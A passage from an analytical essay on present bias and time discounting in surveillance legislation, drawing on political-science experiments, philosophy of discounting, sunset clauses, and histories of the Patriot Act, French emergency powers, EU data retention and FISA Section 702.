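| Bill B | +2 | −6 | +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

If the only citizens were those with discount factors of 0 and 1, both would want Bill A, but a planner who used their average of 0.5 would reject it. Jackson and Yariv prove that this is a general problem. A planner whose rankings never change with the date and never go against a unanimous preference must follow one member's discount factor and ignore everyone who has a different one.

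The problem disappears if everyone has the same discount factor, even if their tastes differ. A planner can also safely use the average if there are only two periods, or if each option has a payoff on only one date.

Majority voting avoids reversals too, because consistent people vote the same way no matter when the bill starts. But its results can form a cycle. If all three citizens vote, Bill A beats no bill by two to one, Bill B beats Bill A, and no bill beats Bill B. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the outcome.

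A plain surveillance bill, with a gain now and a harm later, doesn't cause such a cycle. If the gain is 100 and the harm is 140 a year later, everyone whose δ is below 0.71 supports the bill both this year and next, and everyone else opposes it. So a legislature of consistent members who simply vote yes or no would not reverse itself. It might if members trade votes or rely on a cost-benefit analysis that adds up everyone's gains and losses, because these methods account for how strongly people feel.

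### Elections, blame and secrecy

Politicians also have non-psychological reasons to favour early gains. Suppose a legislator cares about a law only while voters can reward or punish her for it. She faces an election every four years and has a 70 percent chance of winning each one. A bill would bring her credit worth 100 when it starts and blame worth 250 ten years later.

If the next election is six months away, she has to win three elections to still be in office when the blame arrives. Her chance of doing so is 34 percent, so the blame counts as 86. She votes for the bill if it starts today. If it starts in a year, she gets the credit only if she wins the next election, so the credit counts as 70 and she votes against it.

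So far, a vote that changes with the bill's starting date has been the sign of present bias, but here the election causes the change. Just after an election, the same legislator would vote no whether the bill started at once or in a year, because in both cases the credit would count as 100 and the blame as 123. Anyone who uses such changes to look for present bias in politicians has to check whether an election falls between the two starting dates.

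Blame for an attack can have a larger effect. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an attack during the legislator's term, and a proposed surveillance power would do nothing to reduce it. If she refuses the power and an attack follows, she loses 100 from voters' anger. If she grants it and an attack follows, she can say that she gave the police what they asked for, and loses only 20. Her expected loss is 10 if she refuses and 2 if she grants it. She will grant the useless power unless she expects to lose more than 8 over privacy. Present bias wouldn't change her decision, because all this blame lies in the future.

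It is hard to know how severely voters would punish a refusal. Russ Feingold, the only senator to vote against the Patriot Act, won re-election in 2004, but voters had no second attack on the scale of September 2001 to blame him for.

While the NSA's phone records programme was secret, even patient Americans couldn't hold the loss of privacy against anyone at an election. Secrecy hides any gains from voters too, so politicians' fear of blame explains secret surveillance better than hope of credit does. Governments can also hide a cost by making someone else pay it. The economic historian Robert Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments in a crisis often prefer orders to taxes for this reason. With conscription, for example, the budget doesn't show the wages that volunteers would want. Similarly, when a law makes phone companies store records at their own expense, customers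 pay for the storage without seeing it in any budget.

### Privacy as a shared good

One person's data often reveals facts about others. In 2018, police in California identified Joseph DeAngelo, a serial killer, by comparing DNA from a crime scene with profiles that his distant relatives had put on a genealogy website. He had uploaded nothing himself. The same method could expose people who have done nothing wrong.

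The legal scholars Joshua Fairfield and Christoph Engel argue in *Privacy as a Public Good* (2015) that people will protect privacy too little even if they all value it highly, because each person's disclosures also harm others. Suppose 100 people can each gain 5 by giving an app their contacts. Each disclosure does 1 unit of harm to the person who makes it and 0.1 to each of the other 99. Each person is 4 better off if she discloses, whatever the others do. But if everyone discloses, each person gains 5, loses 1 from her own disclosure and 9.9 from the others', and ends up 5.9 worse off, even if none of the harm is delayed.

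Fairfield and Engel see some reason for hope, because in experiments on shared goods, people cooperate more than simple self-interest predicts, especially when they can talk to each other or punish those who don't contribute. But giving each person more control over her own data does little to reduce the harm she does to others.

In principle, a vote solves the problem, because all 100 people can decide together to ban the app from collecting contacts. Voting works less well when the harm falls on a minority. If a surveillance law would make 90 people better off by 1 unit each and 10 people worse off by 20 units each, it would pass by 90 votes to 10 and do a net harm of 110 units.

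### Whether politicians are impatient

Researchers have rarely asked politicians to choose between early and late benefits. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) asked more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada to choose between two plans for a hypothetical major bridge in very poor condition. The council could make quick repairs that would last ten years, or build a new bridge that would last at least 60 years, but construction would take five years and disrupt traffic.

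In each of three yearly surveys, most of the Canadian local politicians chose the new bridge over the repairs. Support for the bridge was about 12 percentage points lower when the question described longer commutes and frustrated residents in more detail and made the repairs quicker. Politicians nearer to an election were no more likely to choose the repairs. This may be because Canadian local politicians who run again usually win, or because elections affect their choices only in the last few months before the vote.

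The politicians' beliefs about voters mattered more. Nearly half said that voters focus on the short term, and 35 percent said the long term. Those who thought voters were short-sighted were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge. They may have been giving in to what they thought voters wanted, but impatient politicians may also simply assume that everyone else is impatient. National and regional politicians in 11 countries also tend to see voters as more short-sighted than ordinary citizens do.

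An earlier experiment compared members of parliament with citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. According to the abstract of *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017), politicians have "distinct" time preferences, but the overall difference reported in the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* is tiny. On average, politicians would wait two years for an investment to pay off if the later payoff reached 14.3, compared with 14.6 for citizens, and the margins of error overlap. Mentioning an election made no reliable difference to the politicians' answers. These results are evidence against politicians being unusually impatient, but this kind of comparison can't separate present bias (β) from long-run discounting (δ).

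In *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, Cronert and Nyman (2023) surveyed 3,925 Swedish local councillors. They suspected that some wouldn't admit to acting for electoral reasons, so they asked indirectly, using a proposed bicycle path. Councillors read a list of drawbacks and said only how many would make them less likely to support the path. For a randomly chosen half, the list included one more drawback, that work wouldn't start until after the next election. Among members of governing coalitions, that half counted 0.175 more drawbacks on average, which suggests that the late start put off about 17 percent of them. The effect was over three times as large among those who thought their coalition had an even chance of staying in power as among those who felt certain it would.

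However, these politicians generally thought that cutting investment would lose votes. Swedish municipalities have invested more when elections were close. This may be partly because voters can see a path or a bridge going up long before they can use it. A surveillance law can also earn politicians credit early, on the day it passes.

### When a legislature accepts a risk now

Refusing a surveillance power means accepting a visible risk now to avoid a harm later. This is close to what Alan Jacobs, one of the political scientists behind the Social Security experiment, calls a policy investment, in which a government imposes short-term burdens for a long-term purpose. Jacobs (2004), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Timing*, points out that elected governments make very different choices of this kind, although they all face voters every few years. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, British public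 debt fell from about 75 percent of national income to below 30 percent, while Belgium's rose from 50 to 120 percent. Economic conditions explain only part of the difference.

In his later book *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), a study of pension policy in four countries, Jacobs identifies three conditions for such investments. Politicians have to be safe enough at the next election to survive the early costs. They have to believe the policy will bring a large enough long-term benefit. And they need institutions that let them overcome opposition from organised groups that would bear the costs.

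On a surveillance bill, legislators are electorally safe if they could vote no and still keep their seats after an attack. Those with large majorities may be safe in this sense. Agreement between the parties can help the others, since a party that also voted no can hardly blame its rivals for doing so. Organised opposition to a no vote is likely to come from police and intelligence agencies, which know more about the threat than legislators do and can say that lives are at risk.

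The belief in a long-run benefit may be the hardest condition to meet. A legislature that refuses to grant a power this year can't stop the next one from granting it. If the bill has a 20 percent chance of passing each year after that, the refusal has only an 11 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.8¹⁰). A legislator would then bear the whole political risk now for a small chance of preventing the harm. Swedish councillors seem to think about investments this way. Cronert and Nyman asked them about several considerations, and the councillors gave the most importance to wide support in the council and to the likelihood that a new government would leave the decision alone.

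Legislators should still find it easier to refuse a power than to repeal it later. Cronert and Nyman asked councillors about a cleaner power plant whose benefits exceeded its costs. The councillors were noticeably less willing to support it if the municipality had to raise taxes or cut spending than if it had to postpone tax cuts and spending increases. People generally mind losing something they have more than failing to gain it. If legislators treat security in the same way, repealing a power that the police already use will feel like a loss, even to members who would never have voted for it.

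### Emergencies and the ratchet

Critics of emergency laws claim that frightened governments adopt bad policies. They also claim that powers granted in an emergency outlast it, so each crisis leaves the state stronger than before. These claims are easy to confuse, but a bad policy may end quickly, and a policy that was sensible at first may continue for decades after it stops being useful.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject both claims in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They assume that a government which already uses its powers sensibly can increase security only by reducing liberty. The best balance moves towards security when a threat grows and back when it passes. On this view, a calm and well-informed government would also impose new restrictions after an attack. Posner and Vermeule accept that officials feel fear, but argue that fear can also make people act on a real danger they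 had neglected. They doubt that judges, who know less about the threat, can tell a panicked decision from a sound one.

Critics of the ratchet theory argue that nobody has given a convincing reason why government powers should only grow. American governments have given up many wartime powers, and Americans today have far more protection for free speech than they had in 1800, despite the wars since then.

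Higgs draws his evidence for the ratchet from twentieth-century American government, mainly during the two world wars and the Depression. He accepts that the state shrinks after a crisis, but says that it doesn't return to its earlier path. New agencies and the people who benefit from them defend what they have gained, courts have approved the new powers, and the public has got used to them. Most of his evidence is about spending and economic controls, so it applies to surveillance only by analogy.

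Scholars of civil liberties have made the case more directly. Oren Gross argues that emergency powers gradually become part of ordinary law. David Cole describes how governments first use harsh measures against foreigners, which few voters mind, and later extend them to citizens. Geoffrey Stone argues in *Perilous Times* (2004) that American governments repeatedly went too far in suppressing dissent in wartime. His history supports the claim about panic better than the claim about a ratchet, because many of the restrictions he describes ended.

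Each side can cite a law from the First World War. Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917 and extended it in 1918 with the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to use abusive language about the government or the flag. Congress repealed the Sedition Act in 1920, but the Espionage Act is still in force, and prosecutors used it to charge Edward Snowden in 2013.

A ratchet like the one Higgs describes can exist even if governments repeal most of their new powers after each crisis. Suppose a government's powers stand at 10, rise to 20 in a crisis and fall back to 14, then rise to 24 in the next crisis and fall to 18. The government has given up 60% of its new powers each time, but its total has still nearly doubled. However, a lasting increase isn't proof of a ratchet, because the threat may have grown permanently, or new technology may have made surveillance cheap enough that the government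 would have adopted it without any attack.

To test the ratchet, researchers would need a list of all the powers that governments sought in emergencies, including those that legislatures refused or later repealed, because a list of surviving powers leaves out the cases that count against it. They would also need to study countries that had similar threats and technology but suffered no attack, to estimate what would have happened without one. Temporary laws are especially useful evidence because a legislature has to decide whether to keep them.

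Testing for panic requires evidence about what officials knew when they decided. Critics would have to show that people with the same information, but more time or less fear, would have chosen differently. Posner and Vermeule would have to show that governments adopted measures that matched the danger as it appeared then, and gave them up as the danger fell. Much of this evidence is in classified files, which historians may not see for decades.

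## When it is a mistake to give the near term more weight

Economists call present bias a bias because it makes people depart from their own plans. In the earlier example, a legislator with a β of 0.5 considers a surveillance programme that gains 10 at once and loses 15 over the next ten years. She rejects it if it would start next year and adopts it if it would start today. She can hardly be right both times, but the reversal alone doesn't show which judgment is mistaken.

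### The case for the long-run view

The usual reason for trusting her earlier judgment is that it is the only one she made when the gain and the harm were both in the future, so neither had the advantage of being immediate. On the day of the vote, the gain is immediate, so she has an interest in it. For the next ten years, with the gain past, only the harm is left, so she would want to be rid of even a good programme.

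In *A Restriction Maybe, But Is It Paternalism?*, the philosopher J.D. Trout describes someone who wants a pastry every morning but also wants to retire with more money. These desires conflict, and she also wants the willpower to save. Paternalism means interfering with people against their will for their own good. Trout concludes that a rule that helps her carry out her long-term plan isn't paternalism, because it isn't against her will. His test is whether a fully informed person who also knew her own biases would have decided differently.

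That works for people who would reject their choice of the pastry on reflection, but some people think it over and still want it. Planning far ahead can also make people less sensitive to how an experience will feel. A woman who decides in spring to refuse painkillers after an operation in autumn won't feel the effects of her decision for months, and she may be bad at imagining pain.

Sometimes all of a person's selves would agree that a choice was a mistake. The sophisticated film-goer saw the worst film because she knew she would give in later, but even in week one she would have preferred to wait for the last film, and so would her later selves. The woman who put off her password manager for a year also did badly by the standards of every self. But to the legislator who adopts the programme, the vote looks that day like a net gain of 2.5, so we can call it a mistake only if we side with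 another of her selves. Putting off the repeal of a bad law is more like putting off the password manager, so critics have firmer grounds for calling that delay a mistake than for calling the original vote one.

### Objections to the planner's authority

In *Future Imperfect*, Le Grand (2018) defends some paternalism but doubts that hyperbolic discounting justifies it, because he is unsure whether inconsistency lowers a person's lifetime well-being. The examples of the film and the password manager show that inconsistency can lower it, but not that it always does.

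Le Grand's example is Jane, who is 18 and wants to buy cigarettes. If she doesn't know how dangerous smoking is, the government should tell her and let her decide. If she knows but cares less about the distant future, Le Grand sees no reason to call her preference wrong. He would let the government step in because an 18-year-old can hardly imagine being 65 and ill, and so misjudges how bad it would be. Officials should then compare the gain and the loss over her whole life, without automatically favoring the older Jane. Voters weighing privacy against security may have the same difficulty imagining being wrongly suspected by the police, or being near a bombing, if it has never happened to them.

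Le Grand also considers treating the two Janes as separate people. Young Jane's smoking then harms somebody else, as a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, and the government bargains on behalf of the older Jane, who can't be there. Neither Jane has authority over the other, and young Jane would want something in return for giving up cigarettes, perhaps a generous loan that the older Jane repays.

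Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*, object that when a person departs from her plan, economists decide which choice was the mistake by how they label the change of mind. If they call it present bias, they treat the later choice as the mistake, but if they call it projection bias, which means expecting one's future feelings to be too much like today's, they treat the plan as the mistake.

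Krügel and Uhl discuss an experiment in which office workers chose a snack a week ahead. On the day, the experimenters pretended to have lost the list and let everyone choose again. Workers changed their choice more often if they were full for one choice and hungry for the other. The experimenters concluded that people had mispredicted what they would want. Krügel and Uhl reply that the workers who were full when they planned may have known they would want chocolate and tried to stop themselves from having it. The experimenters didn't offer a binding choice, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. In a similar study, smokers who had smoked as usual predicted their later craving about as well as smokers who were already craving a cigarette. But those who had smoked as usual asked for less money to put off smoking during that later craving, perhaps because they foresaw it and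 disapproved of it.

The same doubt affects a legislature that, in a quiet year, forbids itself to widen surveillance after an attack. Someone who expects present bias will see the ban as protecting a sound plan, while someone who expects projection bias will say that the calm legislators underestimated how much they would want protection. But frightened legislators who make a new power permanent may be showing projection bias too. Krügel and Uhl recommend not intervening until someone has shown which self is mistaken. That advice is easier to accept for a person choosing snacks than for a legislature, where leaving a frightened majority alone means everyone else must live under its law.

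Some critics reject the search for a "true" preference altogether. In *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, Sugden (2020) finds an early example of that search in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where Hume treated the far-sighted preference as the true one and the short-sighted one as an error. Sugden thinks this doesn't fit Hume's own psychology, in which a belief can be false but a desire can't, because a desire doesn't represent anything. Elsewhere, Sugden describes a person as made up of all the selves who act at different times, so the planner has no special standing. Whitman and Rizzo (2015) argue in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism* that even if inconsistency were irrational, officials would have no right to declare one of the conflicting preferences the true one.

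Ericson and Laibson point out that people can also favour the present without being inconsistent over time or wanting a commitment device. A legislator who would adopt the programme whatever its start date is not going back on a plan of her own, so a critic of her vote needs an objection other than inconsistency.

### Officials with the same bias

Even if the long-run view is right, somebody has to enforce it, and the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman doubt that officials can. Their *Little Brother Is Watching You* argues that policies meant to correct people's biases tend to expand, and that the danger is greatest if policymakers share those biases. Cato Unbound's *The Rise of the New Paternalism* (2010) counts judges and voters among the policymakers. Kiesling, in *Whitman and Worstall*, asks why anyone would let officials overrule people's hyperbolic discounting if officials probably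 discount the same way. She quotes the writer Tim Worstall, who says he knows of no politician who looks beyond the next election and cites the pensions that British governments promised and couldn't afford.

Worstall's claim is too strong. In the experiment with the ageing bridge, most of the Canadian local politicians chose a new bridge over quick repairs. Officials can also share a bias without acting on it in every decision. Even a strongly present-biased legislator can write a sensible rule that takes effect in two years. She is least reliable when she can earn credit the same evening, as with a surveillance bill just after an attack.

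Hume thought rulers were as short-sighted as anybody. His remedy for short-sightedness was to give a few people an immediate interest in making everyone act justly. To protect privacy this way, a legislature has to give some people that interest, for example by setting up a body whose members' reputations depend on catching abuses.

### Whose liberty and whose security

When Jane smokes, she both enjoys the cigarettes and risks the cancer, but surveillance may protect some people now and harm others later. Suppose Anna gains 10 from a programme today and Ben loses 15 from it in ten years. Anna supports it whether it starts this year or next, she never regrets it, and correcting for present bias wouldn't change her mind. Her reasoning about her own interests is sound, so if she does anything wrong, it is to treat Ben unfairly.

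In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2010) distinguishes trade-offs within one life from trade-offs between lives. A driver who has to wear a seat belt loses a little freedom and gains safety herself. Airport checks are similar, since every passenger puts up with them and is safer as a result. But if a passenger complains about some Muslim men praying before a flight, and the airline removes them, the men lose liberty and the passenger gains whatever security there is. Waldron thinks this raises much more serious moral questions, because rights are supposed to limit what a majority can demand of a few people for its own benefit.

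He draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who accepted that a person may go to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, but denied that society may make the same trade among its members, because society is not one person who feels both the pain and the relief. John Rawls, who disagreed with Nozick about much else, agreed on this point. If they are right, adding up everyone's gains and losses over time can hide an injustice even when the discount rate is correct.

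Storing everyone's phone records falls between the cases of the seat belt and the removed passengers. When the law passes, everyone gives up some control and may gain some safety. Later, the police search the records of particular people, and a voter can often guess whether she will be one of them. Gross (2009) argues in *Security vs. Liberty* that people accept harsher powers when they feel sure that the government won't use them against people like themselves. They then weigh what he calls "our security and their liberty".

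Gross also objects to the image of a balance, which suggests that someone can identify both interests and measure them on one scale. He expects fear, vivid memories and short-sightedness to bias the result consistently towards security in a crisis. One remedy he discusses comes from American free speech law, where a court can refuse to consider a feared harm, however terrible, unless it is likely enough. Such a threshold prevents tiny probabilities from dominating the decision. It would also exclude a real but very small risk of a catastrophe, so it suits ordinary speech cases better than nuclear terrorism.

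His evidence comes mostly from general research on how people judge risk, and little of it measures how heavily people discount lost liberty. But his point about whose liberty is at stake doesn't depend on that research, because even a calm and patient majority could make itself safer by sacrificing other people's liberty. Rejecting the metaphor of balance doesn't remove the choice between liberty and security either. Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance* notes that the metaphor keeps coming back after people reject it, especially in arguments about surveillance.

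### People who come later

The people harmed may be the next generation rather than a minority. Philosophers use the term "pure time preference" for giving a benefit or harm less weight merely because it comes later, not because it is less certain or the people affected will be richer. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the date of a person's happiness makes no difference to its value. The mathematician Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination, the same failing that Le Grand finds in Jane.

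Derek Parfit compared time with distance in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it, the injury matters just as much whether it happens tomorrow or in a hundred years. Few people would discount a wrongful imprisonment for each mile between the prison and the capital, but a pure discount rate of 5 percent a year would make one wrongful imprisonment today count as much as about 130 a century from now (1.05¹⁰⁰).

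This argument still allows some discounting. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that nobody will be left to suffer the harm, a harm 30 years away keeps 97 percent of its weight, compared with 23 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent a year. Governments also discount future money because people will probably be richer and need it less. That reason hardly applies to privacy, since a higher income doesn't make wrongful imprisonment any easier to bear.

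The argument is weaker within a single life. The economist Bryan Caplan holds that a person should give her future satisfaction the same weight as her present satisfaction. If he is right, ordinary impatience is a mistake too, even in someone whose plans never change. Rizzo and Whitman respond to his view in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*. Parfit thought that a person could reasonably care less about a distant future self who would share few of her memories or aims. He added that if she harms that self badly, we can criticise her morally, much as if she had harmed somebody else.

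The main reply to Sidgwick and Ramsey is that their view is too demanding. If a sacrifice of 1 today would bring 0.01 to each of the next thousand generations, the total gain is ten times the sacrifice. People who gave all generations equal weight would have to keep making such sacrifices until they had little left. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999) that people have no moral duty to do this, and that each generation may give itself more weight than it gives later generations.

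If a generation gives itself a weight of 1 and every later generation the same smaller weight, β, it is using the beta-delta formula with a δ of 1. A country could therefore have a β below 1 without any weakness of will, because its citizens think some partiality towards themselves is legitimate.

But Arrow's reply concerns how much people must give up to benefit their successors, and it is less convincing as a justification for harming them. A parent may spend her savings on her own children instead of a stranger's, but she may not leave broken glass where the stranger's children play. Building a database and leaving it unprotected is closer to leaving the glass. If a government refuses to build the database and an attack follows, it has failed to prevent a harm that somebody else caused. However, governments have a special duty to protect the people they govern, so the distinction between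 causing harm and failing to prevent it can't settle the question alone.

### Survival first

The strongest defence of acting on the near threat is that people have to survive before they can enjoy privacy or anything else, and that those who survive can deal with the distant harm when it gets closer. This gives a patient and fair-minded legislature a reason to put security first.

The first claim goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people set up a sovereign to be secure from each other and from outsiders. Waldron (2009), *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, examines whether anyone can enjoy any right without security. If no one can, people who say they would bravely accept more danger for the sake of their rights have misunderstood what they are choosing.

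Hobbes, though, took safety to mean more than bare survival. Waldron's *Safety and Security* quotes his definition of it as "a happy life so far as that is possible". People also need security from their own officials. In July 2005, London police looking for bombers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an electrician who had nothing to do with the attacks. The claim is most persuasive when a threat could destroy a society or kill a large part of it, and very few terrorist plots could do that.

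The second claim depends on whether people will still be able to avert the harm later. Suppose a surveillance programme brings a gain of 4 now and will later turn out to be worth either a further +10, with probability 0.6, or −12, with probability 0.4. The legislature can adopt the programme now, or give up the 4 and wait until it knows which. The legislature doesn't discount the future and has no present bias.

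| Choice | If the programme proves good (0.6) | If it proves bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way to end it | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 − 12 = −8 | 5.2 |
| Wait, then adopt only if it is good | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Adopt now, and end it if it is bad | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 | 10 |

If nobody can end the programme, the legislature should wait, even though adopting it is better than never having it. If the legislature can end it before the harm of 12 occurs, it should adopt the programme at once. The gains, harms and probabilities are the same in both cases. The option value of being able to stop is 4.8 (10 − 5.2), which is the expected harm that stopping avoids (0.4 × 12). Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this kind of argument in 1974 about building on wild land, which a later generation can't easily restore.

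Present bias can also do less damage when a programme is reversible. If the programme is permanent, a legislator with a β of 0.9 values adopting it at 5.08 and waiting at 5.4, so she waits. If her β is below about 0.83, she adopts it, which is the worse choice. When she can end the programme, adopting it is right whatever her β, provided she ends it if it proves bad.

An urgent threat can make it better to start now than to wait. If the immediate gain were 5 instead of 4, even a permanent programme would be worth 6.2, more than the 6 from waiting. Waiting is also worth less if the legislature learns nothing from it. With an immediate gain of 4, if legislators could find out how a programme works only by running it, they would be choosing between 5.2 and zero, and should go ahead. They might learn by waiting if another country were already running a similar programme, or if they could try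 it in one region first.

The power to end a programme is worth little if nobody uses it. If the legislature has only a one in two chance of ending a bad programme, adopting the programme now is worth 7.6. With these figures, any chance above one in six makes adopting better than waiting. But if the bad outcome were −30 instead of −12, the chance would have to be above two in three. That is a lot to expect of legislators who may put off an unpopular repeal every session, which is one reason for a sunset clause.

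Some effects of surveillance also last after the law ends. Officials can delete their own copy of the phone records but not a copy that a thief has sold. The Dutch could have destroyed their population registers in 1939, but by the summer of 1940 the occupiers controlled them. Closing the Stasi didn't quickly restore East Germans' trust in each other. If ending a programme avoids only 1 of the 12 units of harm, adopting the programme is worth 5.6, and the legislature should still wait.

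Deaths are irreversible too, so the same reasoning can favour security. If an attack during a year's delay kills people whom the programme would have saved, a later vote cannot reverse those deaths, and the 4 should include them.

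## Expiry dates and other limits on surveillance powers

Constitutional rights, bans and warrants can restrain a legislature that expects to act rashly after an attack. Sunset clauses, deletion rules and regular reviews suit a legislature that is unsure what a surveillance power will do, because they leave it free to change the decision later. Cofone's voucher experiment looked for the same two needs, restraint and flexibility, in individuals.

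### Tying a legislature's hands

A ban in an ordinary law is a weak commitment device, because the next majority can repeal it. A constitutional right is much stronger, because amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which would be very hard to arrange in the weeks after an attack. But amending it is just as hard if the attack shows that the old rule was a mistake.

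A milder limit is a compulsory delay between the vote on a power and the date it takes effect. The legislator with a β of 0.5 who adopts the programme that gains 10 and costs 15 would reject it if the gain came a few weeks after her vote. The delay would be less effective if her gain were credit from voters, since she gets that on the day of the vote.

A warrant requirement applies to each search instead of the whole programme. An investigator who wants to read someone's messages has an immediate reason to do so, and the judge who has to approve the search usually doesn't. The state can therefore keep a useful power while judges refuse bad uses of it. But requiring a warrant to search records doesn't limit their collection, so a thief could still steal them, or a later government could ignore the rule and search them.

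### Keeping the decision open

A deletion rule takes effect without another vote, so legislators can't put it off. If the state deletes everyone's call records after two years instead of 30, a thief can steal only two years of them. Deleting older records may reduce security only slightly. A 2011 European Commission review of police requests for stored phone and internet records found that about 90 percent were for data no more than six months old. However, police tended to need the older records for especially serious crimes.

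Legislators may learn from a review what a power has achieved and still not act on it. In January 2014 the oversight board advised ending the NSA's phone records programme, but Congress didn't do so until June 2015, when the law behind it was expiring.

A sunset clause ends a surveillance power unless a majority renews it. Without one, the power continues until a majority repeals it, which a naive legislature may keep putting off. The clause therefore helps with procrastination over repeal and preserves some of the option value of being able to stop. It does not correct the bias in the original vote, because renewing a power is much like adopting it again.

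Suppose each renewal brings the same immediate gain of 10 and later costs of 15. A legislator with a β of 0.5 will always vote to renew the power on the day the new term begins, but would vote against renewal a year earlier. An early vote therefore protects better against present bias than a vote on the last day, though members who refused early could still change their minds at the deadline.

A fixed expiry date also helps because legislatures often adopt surveillance powers just after an attack, and a renewal vote set years ahead will usually fall in a calmer time. If attacks come at random, once every ten years on average, and people stay frightened for a year after each one, only about 10 percent of renewal votes will fall in a frightened year. But over five renewals, the chance that at least one will is 39 percent. If the legislature makes the power permanent in that vote, the earlier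 calm votes no longer matter. A very short term doesn't solve the problem, because the first renewals will come while people still fear the original attack.

Deadlines can also help people who want to renew a law unchanged. Suppose a legislator values a reformed power at 8, the existing power at 5 and a lapse at 0. With months to go, she holds out for the reform. On the last evening, if the only bill available renews the existing power, she votes for it because she prefers it to a lapse. Supporters of the existing power thus have a reason to delay until the deadline. This works only if a lapse would do real damage, because she can safely refuse if surveillance will continue for months anyway.

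### The Patriot Act's expiry dates

Congress put an expiry date of 31 December 2005 on 16 surveillance sections of the Patriot Act. Two weeks before that date, The New York Times revealed that the NSA had been intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants, and on the same day the Senate failed to get the votes to end debate on a renewal. Congress passed two short extensions and then, in March 2006, made 14 of the 16 sections permanent. The expiry date therefore led to a single round of debate on most of these powers.

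The two exceptions were Section 215, which covered business records, and a power to tap a suspect who keeps changing phones. Congress renewed them several times, once in a defence spending bill. President Obama was in France when they were about to expire in May 2011, so he had a machine in Washington sign the extension minutes before midnight.

By then the government had been using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk for five years, relying on a secret interpretation of the law. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon who knew about the interpretation, warned the Senate that people would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned of it, but he couldn't say what it was. The public could hardly judge a renewal without knowing what the power did, and waiting for more information helps little if officials keep it secret.

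The next expiry date, 1 June 2015, came two years after Snowden's leaks and soon after a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 didn't authorise bulk collection. The powers lapsed briefly before Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, a substantial reform that ended the bulk programme. In 2011, the sunset clause had led only to an unchanged renewal. The most obvious difference in 2015 was that the public knew about the programme, although the court ruling had also weakened the case for renewing the powers unchanged.

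Section 215 lapsed again on 15 March 2020, and Congress didn't revive it. The House and Senate had passed different versions of a renewal. In May, a Senate proposal to require a warrant for people's web browsing records failed 59 to 37, one vote short of the 60 it needed. The House dropped the bill after President Trump threatened to veto it. Trump was angry that the FBI had used a different part of the law to surveil a former adviser to his 2016 campaign. His threat is therefore poor evidence that anyone had decided Section 215 did more harm than good.

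The lapse also had limited effect, because the government could still use Section 215 in investigations that had already begun, and an older, narrower power to obtain business records remained. In its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counted 268,369 identifiers, such as phone numbers, in the business records the government obtained in 2025, up from 63,260 the year before.

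### France's emergency and Europe's stored records

President François Hollande declared a state of emergency in France on the night of 13 November 2015, when gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Prefects, who represent the government locally, could then order house searches without a judge's approval, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes. Parliament had to renew these powers every few months and did so six times.

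On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande said he would let France's state of emergency end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week, Parliament instead extended the emergency by six months. Legislators may have been frightened, or they may have reasonably concluded that the danger was greater than they had thought.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, but only after Parliament had put milder versions of several of its powers into ordinary law. Officials could still, for example, close places of worship and forbid a suspect to leave his town, but they now needed a judge's permission to search a home. Parliament set the most disputed powers to expire at the end of 2020. It extended them that December, two months after one man beheaded the teacher Samuel Paty and another killed three people in a church in Nice. In 2021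 it made them permanent. Two sets of expiry dates had led to better safeguards without ending the powers.

The European Union's 2006 data retention directive, which followed the bombings in Madrid and London, had no expiry date. Much like the imagined bill to store everyone's call records, it required member states to make phone and internet companies keep such records for six months to two years. The Commission's 2011 review recommended keeping the system, with changes.

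The European Court of Justice annulled the EU's Data Retention Directive in April 2014 because it interfered too much with the rights to privacy and data protection. The directive covered everyone, including people with no link to any crime, and didn't require a court or independent body to approve access to the communications records. The judges didn't need to wait for a particular catastrophe, and they didn't have to face voters after the next attack. Constitutional rights are useful commitments in large part because judges don't face that pressure from voters. But the ruling came eight years after the directive, and companies had been storing records for most of that time.

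The European court's ruling also didn't automatically cancel national laws. The British government said that police would lose access to vital records, and Parliament passed a replacement law in about a week in July 2014. That law expired at the end of 2016, when a permanent one replaced it. In 2020 the European court kept a general ban on making companies store everyone's records, but it allowed a country facing a serious threat to national security to order this for a limited time, if a court or independent body could review the order.

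### What Section 702 allows

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the most recent test of a sunset clause. The rest of FISA, which dates from 1978, generally requires the government to show a special court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed this requirement for foreigners outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains how it worked. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sent the court a certification with the rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. Once the court approved the certification, the government could order American phone and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications for up to a year.

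The agencies can't target an American, but they do collect emails that an American sends to a target. They can then search the collected data for the American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Most of the argument about Section 702 is over these searches.

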